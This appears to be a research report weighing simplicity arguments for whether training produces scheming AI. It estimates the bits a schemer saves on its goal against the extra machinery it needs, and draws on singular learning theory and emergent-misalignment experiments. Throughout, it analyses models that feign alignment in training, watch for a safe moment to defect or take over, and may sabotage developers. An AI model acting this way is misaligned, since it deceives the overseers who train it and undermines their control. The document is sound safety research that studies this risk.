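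A better measure of simplicity may eventually be available. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) notes that description length is hard to quantify for neural networks, and proposes measuring how nonlinear a network's function is, based on the degree of a polynomial that represents it. Like Lempel-Ziv complexity, this is a property of what the network computes, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a goal.

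### What a parameter costs in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory measures complexity by how precisely the data determine a solution's parameters, so it doesn't require choosing a programming language. In the free energy, n × L_n + λ × log n, λ measures complexity. In the regular case, where even a small change to any parameter makes the predictions worse, λ is half the number of parameters, so each parameter adds half of log2(n) bits.

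The number of bits per parameter depends on how precisely the data determine it. With n examples, they determine it to within about 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes log2(√n) bits. For ten trillion tokens, the precision is about one part in three million, so each parameter takes about 21.6 bits and fifty take about 1,080. If a solution without those fifty parameters predicted equally well, the odds would favor it by about 10^325 to 1. This calculation does not depend on the total number of parameters in the model.

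The cost is not very sensitive to n. With ten billion tokens instead of ten trillion, each parameter would still cost about 17 bits.

This makes Carlsmith's conversion rate of one parameter per bit more important than it looks. If a 50-bit pointer takes 50 regular parameters, the penalty is 1,080 bits. If the network packs the pointer into as few parameters as the precision allows, it takes only three, and the penalty is little more than 50 bits, a slope of about 1. So the penalty for the same pointer could be 20 times as large depending on how the network stores it.

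Neural networks are not regular, however. Many of their parameters can change without affecting the predictions, and these add no penalty. That may help schemers. A training saint loses reward if its pointer moves away from the specified goal, so the data constrain that pointer. A schemer could in principle switch from one long-term goal to another and behave the same in training, so the parameters that determine which goal it has would add no penalty. This resembles the advantage schemers get from having many possible goals. But λ describes small changes around a single solution, and a pointer halfway between two goals may not point at anything useful, in which case those parameters are penalized too.

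Daniel Murfet's *Simple versus Short* shows that the penalty on a program can differ from its length even when the program uses all of its bits. Murfet considers a universal computer that reads a program from a tape and may misread symbols with some small probability. These error probabilities are the parameters of the statistical model. A symbol adds nothing to the penalty if misreading it has no effect on the output, and adds the full half of log n if a single misreading changes the output. A symbol adds less than the full amount if the program uses it but can recover from misreading it, for example by running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote.

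Suppose the loss rises with the square of a small change in an ordinary parameter, but with the fourth power of a small change in an error-corrected one. The penalty for an error-corrected parameter is then a quarter of log2(n). For ten trillion tokens, that is about 11 bits, compared with 22 for an ordinary parameter. A Bayesian learner would therefore prefer a goal that takes 80 error-corrected parameters to one that takes 50 ordinary parameters, because the longer goal has a smaller total penalty.

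Murfet doesn't know whether training real networks has this preference for error correction. One possible sign is "backup heads", parts of a transformer that take over when others fail. If the preference is real, a goal's length is a worse predictor of its chances than how well the network tolerates errors in it. A goal that the network represents in several places might have an advantage, but the argument doesn't show whether schemers' or saints' goals are more robust.

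Murfet also warned against assuming a general connection between the Bayesian bias of neural networks and description length before someone had worked out the theory. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) has since supplied part of that theory by constructing a code in which λ determines the extra length of a description. The bias can therefore be called a preference for short descriptions, as long as the code fits the geometry of the network. That claim still has content, because researchers can estimate λ from a trained network without knowing how probable that network was. To use such estimates here, they would need a schemer and a well-behaved model that were otherwise alike.

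### How little it takes to redirect a model

Some experiments from 2025 bear more directly on goals because they change a language model's general behavior with very few parameters. They involve emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect with a single rank-one adapter. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that researchers train while the original model stays fixed. A rank-one adapter adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix, so it has only as many parameters as the column and row together. For one large matrix in a model with 14 billion parameters, that is on the order of 19,000 parameters, or about a millionth of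 the model.

A difference between two models can therefore be tiny relative to their size and still change behavior across many subjects. This result doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a difference. The adapter's size is also only an upper limit on the number of parameters needed, and the adapter works on a model that has already learned what harmful advice and villainous characters are like.

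The same group then asked why models don't learn only to give bad medical advice. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), they found that models can learn this narrow solution if training also penalizes changes to their answers on other subjects. But the general solution reached a lower loss for a given parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the change to the weights. It also held up better when they perturbed it.

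This is a rare comparison of the efficiency of two solutions that both perform well in training but behave differently elsewhere. The result is consistent with training favoring solutions that need smaller changes and tolerate more error. But the general solution also had a lower loss at the same norm, so training may have favored it for its score, without any separate preference for simplicity.

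The comparison also provides little evidence about schemers. The misaligned models gave harmful answers openly, and their training examples rewarded this. A schemer would give the answers its developers want while pursuing something else, and these experiments did not train a schemer and a saint on the same rewards and compare the norms. There is also no established way to convert a difference in norm into odds. To measure the conversion, researchers would need pairs of solutions with a known difference in complexity, and would have to repeat the training many times to see how often it produced each solution.

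## What else the count of bits must include

If training is sensitive enough for a few bits in the goal to matter, a few bits anywhere else in the model matter just as much. That includes any bits that scheming adds to the world model or the planning, which Hubinger assumes are the same in every model when adding up the bits.

### Eight bits on each side

In Carlsmith's imaginary database, the schemer's goal is about 7 bits shorter than a training saint's and about 8.5 bits shorter than a reward-on-the-episode seeker's, so 8 bits is a fair round figure. Let s be the saving on the goal, and let m be the number of bits of machinery that the schemer needs and its rival does not. Under an exponential prior,

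P(schemer) / P(rival) = 2^(s - m)

| Added machinery | Net saving for the schemer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 bits | 256 to 1 in its favor |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 16 to 1 in its favor |
| 8 bits | none | even |
| 12 bits | -4 bits | 16 to 1 against it |
| 16 bits | -8 bits | 256 to 1 against it |

A gentler slope makes the odds less extreme but leaves the break-even point at 8 bits. With the slope of 0.32 found for RNA structures, 16 bits of machinery would give odds of only about 6 to 1 against the schemer.

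So even an exact figure for the goal doesn't show which model is more likely. Someone who thinks m is equally likely to be 0 or 16 bits should give the schemer a probability of 50%, the same as they would have without any estimate of the goals.

Eight bits also encode very little machinery. If a network is like a compact program that gives short names to the things it refers to often, 8 bits are enough to mention one thing that accounts for one reference in 256. A stored rule such as "stop playing along if this is a real chance to take over" would have to mention several things, and at 8 to 10 bits each it could easily take 30 bits, almost four times the saving in the database example. Subtracting 30 bits from Carlsmith's 50-bit ceiling would still leave 20, or odds of about a million to one in the schemer's favor.

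The extra machinery might also add no bits. Hubinger argues that a schemer can work out its strategy as it runs, using the planning ability that every capable model has. If some schemers need 30 extra bits and others need none, the second kind is about a billion times as probable, so m is effectively zero.

The general ability to plan and deceive doesn't belong in m either. In a comment on the AI Optimists essay, Steven Byrnes pointed out that anyone asking about powerful AI is already assuming that training has produced these abilities, however improbable they were beforehand. m should count the bits that direct these abilities toward scheming.

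### Extra reasoning, in bits and in time

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, doubts that differences between models come only from their goals. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to defect, and this reasoning could take extra parameters.

Elsewhere in the same report, Carlsmith says a schemer has to conclude that playing along serves its goal, which he thinks is plausibly easy. It also has to keep checking whether to stop yet, which is harder if developers set traps. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a good moment for a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to tempt people into one. Some schemers would also sabotage their developers' work in the meantime, which takes more reasoning, but a schemer can avoid this by behaving exactly like a reward seeker until an obvious opportunity appears.

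Most writers treat this reasoning as something that takes time, and so weigh a schemer's simplicity against its slowness. Carlsmith is not sure that simplicity and speed can be separated this way, because a model can trade one for the other. It can work out "do well in training" afresh each time, which takes computation, or store the conclusion, which takes the same kind of space as storing a goal.

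In Carlsmith's comparison, a schemer's extra reasoning takes up a much larger share of the model's computation than its simpler goal saves of the parameters. He imagines a network of 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, even on his generous estimate. Carlsmith finds it strange to expect the saving in parameters to outweigh the extra computation, though he adds that both could be too small to distinguish from noise.

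This compares shares of two different resources, so the answer depends on how training treats each. A prior on description length alone ignores running time, so the extra 0.1% has no effect. A well-known measure, also due to Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. On that measure, 0.1% more time adds about 0.0014 bits, and scheming would have to take 256 times as long to cancel an 8-bit saving.

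If time matters because it affects reward, Carlsmith's ranking is right by a wide margin. Suppose that losing 0.1% of the computation does as much harm as losing 0.1% of the parameters. By the scaling law fitted to the Chinchilla data, the loss of a trillion-parameter model would rise by about 1.1 × 10^-5 nats per token, or about 110 million nats over ten trillion tokens. The 8 bits saved on the goal are worth only 5.5 nats.

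The same assumption gives a smaller but noticeable effect in reinforcement learning. A model that fails 10% of 100 million attempts would fail about 3,500 more times, roughly the size of the chance variation in that number (about 3,000). By comparison, fifty spare parameters gave an expected 0.00017 extra successes.

These illustrative calculations assume that scheming takes computation away from the task. Carlsmith mentions models that could do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work, or remember the conclusion instead of reaching it again. A network with idle capacity would lose no reward, so only the bits would be left to count.

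Belrose and Pope describe two more penalties on scheming in the AI Optimists essay. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need would be hard to build. They also cite a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle cue.

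Neither addition comes with a figure in bits. The bias against abrupt changes can't be absolute, since capable models learn to respond very differently to requests that differ by one word. But they learn this because training rewards it, and nothing in training rewards a schemer's switch.

### Circuitry that training never uses

Mallen and Shlegeris discuss this kind of added complexity in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They predict a model's motivations from how far each one leads to behavior that training reinforces, together with "implicit priors" such as simplicity. They note that discussions of simplicity usually consider only the goal, not the whole configuration of weights behind the behavior. A prior over networks applies to all the weights, so it counts the m bits added as well as the s bits saved.

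They also describe how simplicity could work against schemers. A schemer in training may never do anything except pursue reward. The circuitry that would make it act differently in other circumstances then goes unused. A simpler model would leave out that circuitry and pursue reward for its own sake.

In the database example, a schemer that has stored its conclusion needs a pointer to reward, which takes about 15.1 bits, a pointer to its long-term goal, which takes about 6.6 bits, and a rule for when the long-term goal takes over. A reward-on-the-episode seeker needs only the pointer to reward. The schemer is therefore longer by 6.6 bits plus the length of the rule, which makes it at least 100 times less probable, even though its long-term goal is simpler than reward. Only a schemer that works out its strategy afresh keeps the 8.5-bit saving from its simpler goal.

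A schemer that uses general planning to pursue a simple long-term goal has no separate circuitry for defecting that training could remove. The same planning that leads it to play along during training would lead it to defect later, and that planning stays in constant use. Pressure toward simplicity therefore works much more strongly against stored rules for defecting than against this kind of schemer.

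Unused circuitry might also survive for a long time. Reward does not push SGD to change parameters that never affect behavior in training, so only weight decay or noise would remove them. Mallen and Shlegeris say only that the schemer's other tendencies might eventually atrophy. They expect this effect to persist as training continues, unlike the influence of pretraining, which further selection eventually overwhelms.

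A schemer could still need far fewer bits in total than some rivals. Training might produce what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, a mixture of narrow motivations that together earn high reward, perhaps one for each kind of reward function. Five such motivations at 15 bits each would take 75 bits, not counting the conditions that switch them on. A schemer with a 7-bit goal and 30 bits of machinery would be 38 bits shorter than the kludge. But a reward seeker with a single 15-bit goal would be 60 bits shorter than the kludge, so a preference for simplicity would favor the reward seeker most.

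A penalty of several bits may not be decisive either, as a toy model from March 2026 illustrates. *Physics of RL* divides a model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it uses task-specific skills. Both approaches can reach a perfect score, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones.

In simulations where reasoning about reward gave an initial advantage, it could come to dominate if training was diverse enough, however rare it was at first. The boundary for dominance was roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so each extra bit of initial penalty multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor. Training on a very wide range of tasks could therefore overcome a substantial penalty.

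The toy model treats reasoning about reward the same whether the model wants reward for itself or as a means to something else. Diversity would therefore help reward seekers as well as schemers, and the result doesn't show which would win. The post also warns against taking the details seriously, since it assumes, for example, that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model do the task by reasoning about reward. One commenter wanted the model to include an explicit penalty for each skill. If reward-seeking mostly depends on skills that the network must learn anyway, the commenter saw no reason for training to develop both approaches.

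### The choice of language

So far this report has taken the number of bits as given, but a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language shifts the length by at most a constant, which can be far larger than the savings from a simpler goal.

Suppose translating between two languages takes a 200-bit program in each direction. Changing the language can then lengthen or shorten a description by at most 200 bits. But the change can differ between descriptions, so one goal's description might become 200 bits longer and another's 200 bits shorter. If one goal's description is 8 bits shorter than another's in the first language, it could be anywhere from 408 bits shorter to 392 bits longer in the second.

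A much smaller change can reverse the result of the database example. If a language has a 1-bit name for reward and adds one bit to every other name, the schemer's goal at location 100 takes 7.6 bits and reward takes 1. The schemer goes from 8.5 bits ahead to 6.6 bits behind. The number of bits its machinery takes also depends on the language, since "wait for a safe moment" could be one word in one language and a long program in another.

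Carlsmith suspects that many discussions rely on what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is objective and that different measures all track it imperfectly. His impression is that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume the view. He says that without it, people need to specify which kind of simplicity they mean.

A May 2026 post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, makes a similar point using Bertrand's paradox. If a chord of a circle is chosen at random, the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint anywhere in the circle. The post argues that choosing a goal at random for an AI likewise has no definite meaning until someone describes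 how the choice is made.

A commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of spreading probability over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless one builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author replied that there is probably no privileged way to encode goals, and that a selection process can make a rare feature common. For example, hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

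The commenter's argument has some force for very large differences, which may survive a change of language. It doesn't help with a difference of 8 bits, because the length of a goal's description can differ by far more than that between two reasonable languages. The three answers to the chord puzzle, by comparison, differ by at most a factor of two, or one bit.

The network itself could supply the language for counting bits, through either the number of parameters it uses or the complexity measure from singular learning theory. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends that theory to deep reinforcement learning. It proves that the same kind of measure, the local learning coefficient, governs how a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates on different policies (rules for choosing actions). Here the measure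 comes from the geometry of regret, the reward that a policy misses out on.

The learning coefficient applies to a whole policy, so it includes a schemer's machinery as well as its goal. But it can differ from description length in how it counts unused circuitry. A rule for defecting that never affects behavior in training adds its full length to a description. If small changes to the rule's parameters don't affect reward, it should add nothing to the learning coefficient. A preference for a lower learning coefficient would then not favor dropping the rule, though nothing would preserve it either.

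### Whether there is a separate goal to measure

Belrose and Pope object to the idea of a goal slot. Their AI Optimists essay defends goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals summarizes patterns of behavior, against goal realism, the view that goals are real internal causes of behavior. They expect an AI to learn many habits that are activated in particular contexts, and humans may or may not find it useful to describe these habits as pursuing a goal.

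They also argue that a separate goal slot would be inefficient, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal and can't take shortcuts suited to that goal.

Even a network with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any broad sense. Their example is a hospital planning system that generates several plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, they expect it to find odd ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail administrators to prevent lawsuits.

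If they are right, the saving s has no clear meaning. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a similar divide among researchers. Some attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behavior, while others assume that goals are distinct internal states that probing the network can find. One could count a goal's bits only under the second approach. Mallen and Shlegeris also say that their "motivations" describe behavior and imply nothing about mechanisms inside the network.

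Despite this objection, we can still compare the lengths of whole networks, or at least their numbers of parameters. A network that schemes could be shorter or longer than one that doesn't. But the objection removes the reason to think that the difference is 8 bits, or at most 50, because those estimates come from pointers in a goal slot.

Carlsmith replied that explicitly represented goals clearly help explain human behavior. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and understands that the flight will get him there. He thinks AI systems would be goal-directed enough for the argument about schemers if they were as goal-directed as people who plan strategically. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thin sense.

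Carlsmith had already allowed for much of this in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, in the 2023 report. People can take on almost any task described to them, which suggests a general planning ability that works for many goals, and he expects broadly skilled AI systems to have one too. But people also act on habits and impulses, such as taking a cookie when they pass the jar. He suspects that humans fall somewhere between these two pictures, and that advanced AIs will too. Training a network end to end doesn't rule out separate parts, since evolution shaped animals as wholes and they still have distinct organs.

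Scheming is probably a greater burden if models are messy. SGD could not then turn a well-behaved model into a schemer by changing one small part, because the goal would be mixed up with the model's habits and patterns of attention. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally able people who apply to work on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred loves the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion gets in the way.

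In Hubinger's sum, Bob and Fred have the same planning and differ only in their goals. In the messy picture, Bob needs something extra to match Fred. Carlsmith also thinks that scheming may require more goal-directedness than the training tasks require. The StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar adapts flexibly enough to win, but it would need to become much more goal-directed to play well as part of a plan for power. Carlsmith doesn't press the point, because his report is about models that are already strongly goal-directed. Still, anyone who accepts the objection to goal slots has reason to expect m to be larger as well as s to be undefined.

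### The simplest long-term goal of all

A goal slot and a steep penalty on bits together imply the hydrogen prediction, in which training produces a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith used hydrogen as a stand-in and did not claim that it is the simplest goal. Byrnes suggested "blackness" and said that such a goal would obviously be badly misaligned.

Whether simplicity predicts one specific goal depends on how steeply each bit is penalized. Suppose any of 2^50 concepts could be a schemer's goal, and a pointer to the nth concept takes log2(n) bits plus a constant. If each bit halves the probability, the first concept gets only about 3% of the schemers' probability and half lies beyond location 25 million, so the prediction is an obscure goal, not specifically hydrogen. If each bit divides the probability by four, the first concept gets 61%. If each bit of the pointer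 takes a whole parameter that the data fix precisely, and each such parameter takes about 21.6 bits, the first concept is practically certain.

With a slope of 0.32, the typical goal would be almost as obscure as one picked at random from the list. None of these versions predicts a goal related to training unless training affects the order of the list.

Carlsmith is skeptical of such predictions partly because he doubts that the path SGD takes is irrelevant. The prediction also fits poorly with an analogy to evolution, since human goals relate to reproductive fitness in ways we can understand. He notes, though, that evolution probably did depend on its path.

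He also sees a tension with the reason for scheming. A schemer plays along so that training will leave its goal intact. But if SGD keeps simplifying goals even while the model plays along, a model whose goal isn't yet the simplest may have no incentive to start scheming, because its goal won't survive anyway.

Hubinger answered that the model could reason about what kind of model it should be. There is some chance, as a matter of logic, that it is the one training favors, so he argued that it should make sure it also scores well. Carlsmith was not convinced, because a model that can tell its goal is not the simplest has no reason to think training might favor it.

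The salience hypothesis could avoid the hydrogen prediction, but it helps non-schemers too. Suppose training is about gold coins, and hydrogen is at location 1 in the database and gold at location 10,000, so a pointer to gold takes about 13.3 bits more. For a schemer to be as likely to want gold as hydrogen, salience has to shorten gold's pointer by 13.3 bits. If reward was just as salient, its pointer shrinks by the same amount. The schemer's saving against a reward seeker then falls from 15.1 bits to 1.8, and its odds fall from about 35,000 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. If scheming required two bits of added machinery, the reward seeker would be ahead. Carlsmith adds that a schemer could still win if some other long-term goal was both salient in training and simpler than these.
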